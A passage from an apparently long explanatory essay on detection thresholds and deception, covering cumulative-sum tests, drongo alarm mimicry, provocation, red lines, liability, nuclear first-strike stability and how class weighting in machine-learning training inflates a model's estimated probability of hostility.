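Small steps are also weak evidence of hostility. Schelling observes that no government is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, and a hostile neighbour can pass off small deliberate incursions as accidents of this kind.

Suppose a judge can tell hostile neighbours from benign ones with a sensitivity of 0.2 after seeing a single step. A judge who adds up the evidence from 100 independent steps reaches a sensitivity of 0.2 × √100 = 2.0. With the criterion at the midpoint, this judge catches 84% of hostile neighbours and wrongly accuses 16% of benign ones. A judge who assesses each step alone stays at 0.2. With a criterion that also leads to accusing 16% of benign neighbours over the 100 steps, this judge catches only 28% of hostile ones.

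The gain depends heavily on the errors in different steps being independent. If the errors in any two steps have a correlation of 0.1, adding up 100 steps gives a sensitivity of 0.6, and further steps add almost nothing. Errors might be correlated if the judge misunderstands the neighbour's customs and so misreads everything it does in the same direction.

#### The cumulative-sum test

Wald's sequential test also adds up evidence, but it assumes that the neighbour has been hostile or benign from the start. A neighbour may turn hostile after years of good behaviour. With a sensitivity of 0.2, each benign step lowers a simple running total by 0.02 on average, so 1,000 benign steps would take it from zero to about −20. The neighbour could then take about 1,000 hostile steps before the total returned to zero.

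The British statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative-sum test, which never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + ln(likelihood ratio of the latest step)).

The judge raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold. The table compares this method with judging each step separately, at the same rate of false alarms. The figures are approximate averages for steps with a sensitivity of 0.2.

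| Alarm threshold | Benign steps before a false alarm | Hostile steps before the cumulative-sum test raises an alarm | Hostile steps before an alarm if the judge assesses each alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 70 | 170 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 110 | 550 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 9,100 | 210 | 4,200 |

Judging each observation separately works well for large, abrupt changes, according to lecture notes from the University of the Aegean. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that this method ignores past observations, which help most when the change is small. The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms have to be very rare, the cumulative-sum test's worst-case average delay approaches the shortest that any test could achieve, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work.

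The drawback is that every benign neighbour will eventually cause a false alarm. With a threshold of 3 and ten steps a year, this takes about a century on average, so a judge watching 100 such neighbours will wrongly accuse about one a year. Raising the threshold to 5 makes false alarms almost nine times rarer, but it also lets a hostile neighbour take about 100 more steps before the alarm.

*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that fainter steps also take longer to detect. If the sensitivity of each step is 0.1, a test with one false alarm per 1,100 benign steps takes about 250 hostile steps to raise the alarm, instead of 110. If each step also does half as much harm, the total harm before the alarm rises only slightly. The neighbour gains little more by alternating at random between hostile and benign steps, which allows about 130 hostile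 steps before the alarm at a sensitivity of 0.2 and a threshold of 3.

### Provoking false alarms

A low threshold makes a judge harder to attack by stealth but easier to provoke. Suppose the judge responds whenever the probability of danger exceeds t, and a deceiver can produce alarms that look exactly like real ones. The judge should keep responding until there are more than (1 − t)/t false alarms for every real one. That limit is 9 false alarms at a threshold of 10% and 99 at a threshold of 1%. A rational judge should therefore tolerate more deception when a miss is more harmful relative to a false alarm.

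Fork-tailed drongos, birds of southern Africa, get some of their food by exploiting this tolerance. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, studied 64 of them in the Kalahari Desert. Drongos follow other animals, such as meerkats and pied babblers (also birds), and give genuine alarm calls when they see a predator, so the other animals can spend less time looking out and more time feeding. But when another animal finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food when the animal runs for cover. Theft provides 23% of the drongos' food by weight.

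The researchers then tested whether babblers stop believing a bird that repeatedly gives false alarms. They gave 22 babblers food and played each one three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart. When all three calls were the same, the babblers went back to their food sooner after the third. When the third call was of a different type, they stayed away about as long as before. A babbler seems to lose trust in a particular call rather than in alarm calls generally.

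Drongos make 51 types of false alarm call, 45 of which imitate other species. When drongos tried to rob the same target again, they changed their call in 74% of 151 attempts, and they did so more often if the previous attempt had failed. After a failure, drongos that changed their call stole food more often than those that repeated it. This last result rests on only 60 attempts and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it is consistent with the playback experiment, in which the researchers controlled the calls.

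Flower and colleagues suggest that babblers might eventually lose trust in all drongo calls, or judge each drongo by its past honesty if they can tell individuals apart. Ignoring all drongo calls would leave babblers exposed to real predators. Alarm fatigue carries the same danger, but here the drongos benefit from the false alarms.

#### Provocation by a third party

A provocateur can also turn two parties against each other. The Iranian pilots' unconfirmed claim about the jets lost over Kuwait describes something similar. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist to their game between two governments. He knows how reluctant his own country's leader is to act aggressively, and he wants that leader to be aggressive and the other country to back down. He can only send a public message.

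Suppose the other country thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader is aggressive anyway, a 30% chance that he is peaceful but easily frightened, and a 50% chance that he is firmly peaceful. In equilibrium, the extremist provokes only when the leader is easily frightened. The other country knows this, so when it sees a provocation it expects the leader to arm and becomes very likely to arm too. This reaction frightens the leader, so the provocation succeeds even though it contains no threat and everyone knows what the extremist wants.

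The extremist also does harm when he says nothing, because the other country can then rule out the easily frightened leader, and the probability that it faces an aggressive one rises from 20% to 20/70, or 29%. It therefore has more reason to arm than if the extremist did not exist. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both sides would be better off without him, even if his own country's leader is aggressive.

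Neither side gains by being the only one to ignore the provocation, because the other will probably respond to it. A leader who does not react may also look weak. Baliga and Sjöström cite the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament. They write that Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored the militants who carried it out. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, which relieved the pressure on extremists inside Pakistan.

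The result holds only if fear makes each side more aggressive. If fear makes both sides back down instead, a hawkish extremist can't manipulate them, but a pacifist can. He holds a peace rally that emboldens the other country, which frightens his own leader into restraint. A provocation can also fail if the extremist misjudges his leader, who may stay peaceful while the other country arms.

### Hidden thresholds, small responses and memory

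Even if a judge keeps its threshold secret, a rival can find a fixed threshold by taking slightly larger steps until the judge responds. Changing the threshold at random prevents this. Suppose the rival gains the size of its step if the judge doesn't respond, and loses 2 units if it does. If the rival knows that the threshold is 1, it can safely take steps of just under 1. If the judge instead draws a new threshold uniformly between 0 and 2 each time, the rival loses on average whatever size of step it takes. Even if the rival loses only 1 unit when the judge responds, its best step is 0.5, which gains it an average of only 0.125.

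Schelling recommends something similar to states that cannot defend every detail of a commitment. A reputation for sometimes reacting unreasonably may deter small trespasses, much as an occasional booby trap would. But random responses can also hit harmless parties. In the example, a neighbour who accidentally strays by 0.2 would face a response one time in ten, but never under a fixed threshold of 1. Randomness also doesn't protect against a provocateur, who can keep trying until a response comes.

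Small responses work against both strategies. A penalty slightly larger than the value of each slice removes the gain from slicing without starting a war, and a judge who imposes a small penalty on a harmless party does limited damage. Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French troops occupied part of northern Italy that France hoped to annex and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman cut off supplies to the French army until the troops withdrew. France depended completely on those supplies, and a victim without similar leverage may have no small response that works.

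Memory also helps against both, provided that the judge keeps a record of each agent and not just of each signal or incident. A babbler that remembers only which calls were false will fall for a new call, and a state that files each border incident separately has the same problem. A babbler that could remember which drongo lied would not be fooled. This requires recognising the agent next time, so drongos would then benefit from disguising who is calling.

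### Clear or ambiguous red lines

A red line is a threshold that a judge announces in advance. When the line is clear, harmless agents know what to avoid and trespassers have a harder time claiming a misunderstanding. Ambiguity can lead an aggressor to expect no response when there will be one. Schelling suggests that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold.

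When a line is clear, opponents know how far they can go. Altman and Miller study red lines for nuclear programmes, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and argue that each has weaknesses a state can exploit. A line at testing, for example, allows a state to build an untested bomb. A line at enrichment comes much earlier, but whoever enforces it would treat a civilian fuel programme as a threat.

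An announced line also works only to the extent that the judge is willing to enforce it. The foreign-policy analyst Nigel Gould-Davies argues that what states say they will not accept can change quickly. He cites President Obama, who called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line in 2012 and did not order strikes when Syria used them the following year. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, agree that adversaries can ignore red lines, but think it is wrong to abandon them altogether.

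Sometimes governments are ambiguous on purpose. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower said that an attack on Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan just off the Chinese coast, might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it seemed to be part of an attack on Taiwan itself. He thus avoided promising a war over a small island without telling China it could safely take it.

Whether a judge should set a clear threshold or keep it ambiguous depends largely on who comes near it. A clear threshold prevents many false alarms when most of those who approach are harmless, as with airliners near a warship. If most are deliberately testing the judge, ambiguity is better because it makes each test riskier. A judge can also combine the two by setting a clear threshold for the gravest acts and not saying how it will respond to lesser ones.

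The hardest case is an opponent who can approach even the gravest act in small steps. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes from UC San Diego, describes how the Soviet Union might have taken West Berlin during the Cold War. It would send a division to the border to keep order, close the road to the city as an exercise of sovereignty, and then offer to supply the people it had cut off, so that no step was clearly an invasion. In a presentation for the research company NSI (2018), Altman argues that a clear declaration is "no panacea" and that the best deterrent is often a tripwire, such as the Western troops in West Berlin. An attacker would have had to fight them to take the city, and their governments would then have found it very hard not to respond. He warns that placing troops in a disputed area can itself be a provocation, and even a fait accompli.

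## Private costs, social costs and changes to the payoffs

The threshold that is best for the judge can be bad for everyone as a whole, because an agent wrongly treated as hostile suffers too. In the worked example, a needless call to stations disturbed only the ship's own crew, at a cost of 1 unit. Suppose the captain also orders every suspicious aircraft to turn away, and the detour costs a benign aircraft 9 units in time and fuel. A false alarm then does 10 units of harm, but a captain who considers only the ship ignores the 9 that fall on the aircraft, which economists call an external cost.

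As before, 1% of aircraft are hostile, the sensitivity is 2 and a miss costs 100. Counting everyone's losses raises the required likelihood ratio from 0.99 to 9.9.

| What the captain counts | Criterion | False alarms among benign aircraft | Hostile aircraft caught | Cost to the ship, per aircraft | Cost to benign aircraft | Total (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ship's losses | 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 0.32 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
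| Everyone's losses | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

If the captain ignored every aircraft, the total loss would be only 1.00, so the threshold that is best for the ship is worse for everyone combined than having no lookout. Moving to the higher criterion would increase the ship's loss by 0.26 per aircraft and reduce the benign aircraft's loss by 1.28, but airliners have no way to pay a warship to make that change.

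The gap is wider when the response is lethal. The 89% threshold for Iran Air Flight 655 takes into account the 290 people aboard. If a ship's crew considered only its own lives, a mistaken shot would count as no loss, so any chance of an attack would justify firing.

Private thresholds can also be too high. An attacker that slips past one ship may go on to hit others, and a captain who counts only the ship will ignore that too. Suppose a missed attacker does 900 units of harm elsewhere, while turning away costs a benign aircraft nothing. The best criterion for everyone is then −0.16, at which the captain misses fewer than 2% of attackers and wrongly turns away 56% of benign aircraft. If both kinds of external harm are present, the best criterion returns to 1.0, because each error is ten times as harmful as the captain thinks. In general,

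best β* for everyone = best β* for the judge × (1 + a)/(1 + m),

where a is the harm a false alarm does to others for each unit it does to the judge, and m is the same ratio for a miss.

*Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) applies the threshold formula to scientific and medical judgments but leaves open whose losses should count. One of its examples uses DeBaun and Sox's 1991 estimates that a missed case of lead poisoning costs $6,159, a detected case costs $4,361, and wrongly diagnosing a healthy person costs $105 more than correctly clearing them. Missing a case therefore costs $1,798 more than detecting it, and a doctor should act when the probability of poisoning exceeds about 5.5%. But nearly all the cost of a missed case is indirect, mainly the patient's lost earning power. The medical bills are $1,463 for a detected case and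 only $63 for a missed one. Someone who paid only those bills would save $1,400 on every missed case, and would therefore minimize their own costs by never diagnosing lead poisoning.

Published cost ratios can hide the difference between private and social costs. Kaivanto and Steel also use a 1971 estimate by the radiologist Lee Lusted, who put the cost of a false alarm in tuberculosis diagnosis at 1/400 of the cost of a miss. He asked doctors to consider the value of a correct diagnosis to the patient, to society, and to their own self-esteem, reputation and fees. Because the estimate is a single ratio, readers can't tell how far the doctors' own interests moved it, or in which direction.

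### When harmless agents change their behaviour

An airline that expects a warship to turn its flights away may stop using the route. Lawyers and economists call this loss of harmless activity "chilling". Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) makes it central to how much evidence a court should require before imposing a penalty. In his model, people act if their benefit exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of coming under scrutiny, multiplied by the chance that a tribunal then finds them liable and by the size of the penalty. Requiring less evidence raises the expected penalty for harmful acts, but also for harmless ones, because tribunals sometimes mistake one for the other.

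Suppose a lower threshold raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act. If each act does 300 units of harm, society gains about 195 for each one deterred, which is the harm avoided minus the benefit given up. The lower threshold also discourages some harmless acts, and society loses the whole benefit of each of those. If that benefit is about 20 per act, the lower threshold is worthwhile as long as it discourages fewer than about ten harmless acts for every harmful one it deters.

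This calculation doesn't include the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. Kaplow concludes that the best threshold has almost nothing to do with familiar standards such as "more likely than not", and may be much stricter or much laxer. He accepts that a rule like the captain's, which weighs the probability and harm of each outcome, suits decisions about the future, such as whether to approve a drug. But the rule is incomplete when the threshold affects who ends up being judged.

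The captain's threshold may well do that. Suppose the route past the ship is worth between 0 and 5 units more to each benign flight than a detour, with every value equally likely, and that airlines know the ship's false-alarm rate. A flight will avoid the route if its expected loss from being turned away exceeds the route's value. Out of 100 benign flights that would otherwise have come:

| False-alarm rate | Flights that avoid the route | Flights the captain wrongly turns away | Total loss to benign flights |
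|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 5 | 248 |
| 28% | 50 | 14 | 188 |
| 16% | 29 | 11 | 123 |
| 1.6% | 3 | 2 | 14 |

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 50% to 28% almost triples the number of false alarms, because five times as many flights come. An inspector who counted only the aircraft turned away would think the captain had become more careless, although the benign flights are better off. Kaplow describes the same effect in courts, where stricter proof requirements can increase the number of innocent people punished. This increase can also happen without chilling, if officials investigate only after a crime. Stricter requirements then weaken deterrence, which leads to more crimes, more investigations and more innocent suspects.

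Chilling can also raise the proportion of hostile agents among those that still approach. If attackers come regardless, a false-alarm rate of 16% deters enough benign flights to raise the hostile share of approaching aircraft from 1% to 1.4%. The captain's formula then gives a lower criterion, which drives away more benign flights. If the captain keeps adjusting, estimating the base rate correctly each time, the process stops when about 24% of the benign aircraft that come are turned away and 43% of all benign aircraft stay away.

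Kaplow also warns against judging a system by its positive predictive value, the proportion of its penalties that fall on guilty people. If a system deterred every harmful act, everyone it punished would be innocent, whereas a system that everybody defied would punish only guilty people. A low positive predictive value may therefore be a sign of successful deterrence, though it may equally be a sign of bad evidence. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many people the threat had deterred. Kaplow acknowledges that such data are hard to obtain, and his article lists what to measure rather than recommending thresholds. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, the mathematical version of his argument, notes that burdens of proof have analogues in many other settings.

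### Mistaken self-defence in the law

English courts have had to decide who should bear the loss when someone uses force against a person who posed no threat. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police*, relatives of an unarmed man sued after a police officer shot him dead during a raid, mistakenly believing that he was about to attack. A criminal court had acquitted the officer. According to a summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, the House of Lords held in 2008 that an honest belief in an imminent attack is enough for an acquittal, but that a defendant in a civil case must also prove that the belief was reasonable. New Law Journal's *Trespass to the person—Battery—Self-defence* (2008) adds that even a reasonable mistake may not be enough for a civil defence.

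The judges justified the difference by the purposes of criminal and civil law. Criminal law punishes people, and in general should not punish them for an honest mistake. Civil law has to balance the rights of the person who was afraid against those of the person who was shot. A captain who counts only the ship's losses ignores the harm to the person shot.

Both tests concern what the defendant believed, not the threshold for acting on that belief. Read literally, the criminal test favours a person who overestimates danger over one who judges it accurately. An officer who is wrongly certain of an attack has a defence, while one who correctly sees a 10% chance of an attack, and shoots because being shot would be so much worse than waiting, has a weaker claim to have believed that an attack was coming. The requirement of reasonableness reduces this advantage in civil cases. Criminal courts also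 have a partial safeguard. New Law Journal reports that the more unreasonable a belief is, the less likely it may be that the defendant honestly held it.

In the captain's case, a reasonableness rule and a rule of paying for every mistake lead to the same threshold if the court knows the right one. Suppose the court treats a criterion of 2.15 as reasonable and makes the captain pay 9 units for any benign aircraft turned away on weaker evidence. The captain will then use 2.15, as would a captain who had to pay for every mistake. But under the reasonableness rule, the captain pays nothing for the 1.6% of benign aircraft still turned away. To set the criterion, the court also needs to know the base rate and the harm of both errors, whereas a court that orders payment for every mistake needs to measure only the victim's loss.

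The Ashley family's case went ahead although the chief constable had already admitted negligence in planning the raid and offered damages (Foster 2008, *House of Lords on self-defence and battery*). Liability for negligent planning falls on the people who decide what information officers will have and how quickly they will have to act. It gives those people a reason to improve the evidence as well as the threshold, which matters because poor evidence was the best-supported cause of most of the mistaken shootdowns.

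### Making the judge pay for mistakes

Liability raises the captain's cost of a false alarm, while armour and insurance lower the captain's cost of a miss. The table shows what happens if the captain then chooses the criterion that is best for the ship. It excludes the cost of installing armour and treats compensation and insurance payments as transfers that leave the total unchanged.

| Arrangement | Captain's cost of a false alarm | Captain's cost of a miss | Criterion | Total cost to everyone, per aircraft |
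|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| The captain compensates every victim | 10 | 100 | 2.15 | 0.72 |
| The captain compensates one victim in three | 4 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Armour prevents 90% of the damage from a miss | 1 | 10 | 2.15 | 0.21 |
| Insurance pays for 90% of the damage from a miss | 1 | 10 | 2.15 | 0.72 |

If the ship's side must fully compensate victims, the threshold that is best for the ship is also best for everyone. If only one victim in three makes a claim, a court can restore the incentive by tripling the payment to those who do. A fine paid to the government would change the captain's threshold in the same way, but some airlines would still avoid the route because victims would be left with their losses. Compensation removes that reason to avoid the route, but it may also make airlines careless, since they have less reason to repair a faulty transponder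 if they know they will be compensated. Money can't compensate the dead, so liability for a mistaken killing works mostly by changing the behavior of whoever would have to pay.

Liability for only one of the errors can do harm. Suppose again that each missed attacker does 900 units of harm to other ships. A criterion of 1.0 then gives the lowest total cost, 3.2 per aircraft. If the captain has to compensate benign aircraft but owes nothing to the other ships, the criterion rises to 2.15 and the total cost to 5.7. Making the captain liable for both errors would avoid this.

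Doctors face pressure to order too many tests when patients can sue over a missed disease but rarely over a needless test. Kaplow notes that malpractice law may lead doctors to practise defensive medicine and avoid high-risk patients. Patients who lose access to care as a result may never appear in a count of medical errors.

### Reducing the harm of a miss

Armour raises the captain's criterion as far as full compensation does, but it does so by reducing the damage an attack would do, which lets the captain wait for stronger evidence. Backups do the same for a company, which can restore its files after missing an intruder. In the table, armour reduces the total cost much more than compensation does, because it reduces the harm from the attackers that the captain still misses.

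The captain will still tend to buy too little armour. It saves the ship 0.24 units per aircraft, so the captain will not pay more than that, but it saves everyone combined 1.53 units, mostly because a less frightened captain turns away fewer benign aircraft. Those aircraft would gain from helping to pay for the armour.

Insurance leads the captain to the same criterion without preventing any damage. It happens to help here because the captain was too quick to turn aircraft away. If turning away had cost the aircraft nothing, the original criterion would have been right, and insurance would have raised the total cost from 0.32 to 0.57. Economists call the carelessness that insurance encourages moral hazard. Insurance also gives the ship less reason to seek better evidence. Raising the radar's sensitivity from 2 to 3 saves an uninsured ship 0.18 units per aircraft, but an insured one only 0.04.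 An insurer could counter this by leaving more of the loss with the ship or by charging less to ships with good radar, but either would require it to know a good deal about how the captain makes decisions.

### Removing the advantage of striking first

Between two armed sides, protecting weapons can matter more than protecting people. Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that having nuclear weapons does not by itself deter an attack, because the attacker may destroy them first. He examined a journalist's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He calculated that each bomber, even if dispersed and heavily sheltered, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. Any surviving bombers would still have to receive an order, reach Soviet territory with enough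 fuel, get past Soviet defences and destroy their targets.

He wrote that if each side could destroy the other's forces by striking first, they would be like two men in a Western gun duel. Waiting would be extremely risky, even for someone who had no wish to shoot. *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat* (1961), a Harvard Crimson report, describes the same fear in a talk by the economist Morton Halperin. Halperin warned that bombers were vulnerable until they left the ground, so a nation might feel compelled to attack when waiting a few days would have shown that it had no need to.

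Forces that can survive an attack raise the threshold by changing both losses. In Schelling's first model of surprise attack, the loss from being struck first and the loss from attacking a peaceful opponent were both 0.5, so the threshold for striking was 50%. Suppose both sides then put their missiles on submarines that the other can't find. The loss from being struck first might fall to 0.1, because the side that waited can still retaliate. The loss from attacking a peaceful opponent might rise to 1.5, because that opponent will retaliate. The threshold becomes 1.5/(1.5 + 0.1), or 94%.

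Each side's loss from a false alarm rises because the other side's missiles are safe. A state can therefore gain when its enemy's weapons are secure. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, concluded that a country might improve its own military position by cooperating with its enemies. He added that weapons that can devastate cities but cannot destroy missiles may be safer for both sides than weapons aimed at military targets, because they give neither side a reason to strike first.

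Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, applied the argument to false alarms. He wrote that "accidents do not cause war" because somebody still has to decide to attack. If striking an hour sooner brings no advantage, that person can wait for better evidence. The opponent knows this and can be calmer too, so restraint is less likely to unravel. Schelling contrasted survivable forces with warning systems that would give a government a few minutes to launch before its missiles were destroyed. Both can deter an attack, but a government that relies on warning must risk either starting a war by mistake or losing the means to retaliate at every alarm. Governments can spend money on better warning to make false alarms rarer, or on survivable forces to make each alarm less urgent.

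#### Side effects of secure forces

Some ways of protecting weapons increase the risk of accidents. Wohlstetter accepted that dispersing bombers, moving them around and keeping them on alert could all make an unintended war more likely, though by less than they reduced the risk of a deliberate one. Schelling thought even this might be too pessimistic. Keeping armed bombers in the air might lead to more crashes, but a government that knew some of its bombers were safe from attack would have less reason to overreact to a crash.

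Other defences can look like preparations for attack. Wohlstetter warned that forces which could strike first but could not survive to retaliate would suggest an intention to attack, and so might provoke one. Shielding cities has mixed effects on the threshold for striking. A shield raises the threshold by reducing the harm of a miss, but lowers it by reducing the retaliation a country would suffer after striking on a false alarm. A country with a perfect shield could attack without fearing retaliation, so a shield also makes its opponent less secure. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) credits Schelling and his colleagues with helping to persuade the American government that missile defences undermined deterrence, and links their ideas to the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Wohlstetter still wanted some defence for cities in case of an accidental war, when he thought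 it might make the difference between 50 million and 120 million survivors.

Gavin's main criticism is that a government may not want war to be so unlikely. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Halperin wrote that the two superpowers were partly "trapped by our military technology" and might fight a war that neither wanted. But that July, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling recommended planning to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, in a conflict over Berlin, to frighten the Soviet leadership rather than to win battles. Such a plan works by making war more likely. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, later objected that if one side used 3 weapons, the other might use 6 and the first side might then use 12, until somebody decided to launch everything.

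These aims conflict, but that does not refute the argument for secure forces. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin, which it could not hold with conventional troops. The safer both sides felt from all-out attack, the less believable the American threat to start one became. Wohlstetter similarly wrote that the power to retaliate was no answer to limited provocations, for which he recommended better conventional forces. A state that raises its threshold for all-out war needs other ways to respond to smaller provocations, or it will invite an opponent to make small gains one at a time.

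### Responses that a judge can undo

A response that the judge can reverse does less harm if the alarm is false. Wohlstetter's example is the "fail-safe" procedure of the American bomber force. After a serious but ambiguous warning, the bombers took off and flew towards their targets, but turned back at a set point unless they received an order to continue. The alternative was to send them all the way unless they received an order to return.

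The default determines what happens when a radio fails. Suppose 500 bombers take off and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing its message. If the bombers continue by default, a single false alarm has a 39% chance of sending at least one of them on to attack, and the chance rises to 92% over five false alarms. If they turn back by default, the same fault keeps about one bomber in a thousand out of a real counterattack. The procedure let commanders launch the bombers on weak evidence, before an attacker could destroy them on the ground.

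Even so, sending up bombers or putting missiles on alert is not completely reversible. Schelling pointed out that if both sides go on high alert after an accident, each may be afraid to stand down before the other. Alert forces are also more likely to have accidents and to misread them. He suggested planning in advance how both sides could stand down together, and having observers ready whom each side could invite in to confirm that it was standing down. A government could also tell its rival that an accident had happened, so that the rival didn't have to guess.

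A mild response can also cost the judge so little that the judge uses it too often. Suppose the captain can ask an aircraft to change course slightly, which prevents 60% of the harm of a miss. The change costs a benign aircraft 0.9 units and the ship 0.1. Turning the aircraft away entirely prevents all the harm but still costs a benign aircraft and the ship 10 units in total. If the captain counts everyone's losses, he or she should ask for a change of course when the probability of hostility is between 1.6% and 18%, and turn the aircraft away above that. Without the milder option, the captain should turn aircraft away above 9%. The milder option therefore justifies responding at a lower probability of hostility but turning fewer aircraft away, and it reduces the total cost per aircraft from 0.72 to 0.57 units.

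Suppose the captain must compensate aircraft for being turned away but not for a small change of course. The captain will then ask for a course change whenever the probability of hostility exceeds about 0.2%, which affects 46% of benign aircraft instead of about 10%. The total cost rises to 0.80, higher than it would be if the captain didn't have the milder option. Charging the captain 0.9 units for each needless change of course would solve the problem, but victims are unlikely to claim for such small losses.

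## How training can build in a readiness to see hostility

Liability and armour change the costs a captain faces, whereas the developers of a machine-learning model set the costs themselves through the penalties they apply in training. If they penalise a missed threat much more than a false alarm, the model may learn to overestimate hostility, or to attack readily without estimating hostility at all.

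### Weighted losses and inflated probabilities

Suppose a navy has thousands of old radar tracks, each labeled hostile or benign, and trains a model on them to output the probability a that an aircraft is hostile. The usual loss is −ln(a) if the aircraft was hostile and −ln(1 − a) if it was benign. On average, this loss is lowest when a equals the true probability, so an ideal learner is calibrated.

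To discourage misses, the developers might multiply the loss on hostile aircraft by a weight w. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

−w × p × ln(a) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − a),

which is lowest at

a = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

The weight multiplies the odds of hostility by w.

| True probability of hostility | Ideal output, w = 10 | Ideal output, w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
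| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |

If 100 of 10,000 aircraft that look identical on radar are hostile, then without weights, an output of 1% for every aircraft gives a total loss of about 560, and an output of 50% gives about 6,930. With a weight of 100 on the hostile aircraft, an output of 1% gives a loss of about 46,200, and 50% gives only 13,800. Training therefore pushes the model towards 50%, although only 1% of the aircraft are hostile.

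Real networks behave much as the formula predicts. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in a set of 112,120 chest X-rays, giving the pneumonia cases a weight of 1, 9 or 99. Only the unweighted networks were calibrated. The others overestimated the chance of pneumonia by close to the predicted amount, and running the formula in reverse,

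p = a / (a + w(1 − a)),

restored calibration. A developer who knows the weight can therefore often recover the true probability.

The alternative is to train on the data as they are and lower the threshold afterwards. Elkan (2001) recommended this for the standard methods of the time in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If the weighted and unweighted models learn equally well, they lead to the same decisions. When a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the unweighted model needs a threshold of 1/101, and a model trained with a weight of 100 outputs more than 50% whenever the true probability exceeds 1/101. But only the unweighted model's output is calibrated, so the two models differ in the same way as the captains with accurate and inflated beliefs.

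#### Rebalanced data

Developers can inflate a model's estimates of the probability of hostility without meaning to penalise misses. When hostile examples are rare, developers often duplicate them, or discard benign ones, until the two are about equally common. If 1% of the original examples were hostile, balancing them equally has the same effect as giving each hostile example 99 times the weight of a benign one.

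*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review named after a popular method of creating artificial examples of a rare class, describes a study of 1,566 prediction models built from health records. Rebalancing generally did not help the models rank patients by risk, and it made them overestimate the risks. Another study in the review found that rebalancing improved the trade-off between misses and false alarms only as much as moving the threshold did. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that calibration worsened steadily as the share of copied or artificial examples rose.

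Elkan showed how to convert a probability learned at one base rate into the probability for another, provided that hostile examples look the same in both settings and so do benign ones. A monitor trained on data where half the cases are unsafe might give a case a 90% probability of being unsafe. If only 1% of cases are unsafe in ordinary use, the true probability is about 8%. The conversion is simple but requires knowing both base rates. The review also cites simulations in which recalibration could not always correct the error.

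#### Weights that reduce what a model learns

Weighting may also make the model worse at telling the two classes apart. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays and everyday images, with and without weights. They then adjusted the unweighted networks' outputs with the formula and scored both kinds by the weighted loss. The adjusted networks had a lower average loss in all seven comparisons, even though the weighted networks had been trained to minimize that loss. For pneumonia, with a weight of 99, the average was 0.749 for the adjusted networks and 0.805 for the weighted ones. Final classifications improved less, and in two comparisons they didn't improve at all.

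Their explanation is that with a heavy weight, learning to distinguish between many cases barely reduces the network's loss. With a weight of 99, the ideal output is 96% for a case with a true probability of 20%, and 99.7% for one with 80%, so a network that learns to separate the two barely changes its output. The developers meant to move the criterion, but they seem to have lowered the sensitivity as well.

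This won't necessarily happen on every task. Weighting increases the reward for learning at very low probabilities, and Autor and colleagues accept that it could help where the early stages of learning are easy. Unweighted training can also fail. Elkan noted that when one class is rare, a popular program for building decision trees often simplified the tree so much that it put every case in the common class.

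### When being attacked is expensive

In reinforcement learning, a developer assigns rewards and penalties to what happens to an agent, and training makes the actions that led to higher total reward more frequent. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

Suppose an agent meets another and must strike or hold back. A needless strike costs it 1, and holding back against an attacker costs it L more than striking would have. By the captain's threshold formula, with q as the chance that the other will attack, striking is better when

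q > 1 / (1 + L).

The threshold is 50% if L is 1, 10% if L is 9, and 1% if L is 99. A developer might choose a penalty of 99 only to teach the agent to survive, but the best policy under that penalty is to strike a stranger that has a 2% chance of attacking, even though 49 out of 50 such strangers would not have attacked.

The penalty of 1 covers only the agent's own loss from a needless strike. If a harmless victim also loses 99 and the developer subtracts that loss from the agent's reward, the threshold goes back up to about 50%. Leaving the victim's loss out of the reward makes the agent readier to strike, just as a warship's captain would be if he ignored the harm to airliners.

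#### Policies without beliefs

A weighted classifier outputs a number that someone can correct, but a policy may turn what the agent sees directly into an action, without estimating hostility. Many training methods also teach the agent to predict its future reward, but that prediction combines the chance of an attack with the harm it would do. An expected loss of 0.9 could mean a 10% chance of losing 9 or a 90% chance of losing 1.

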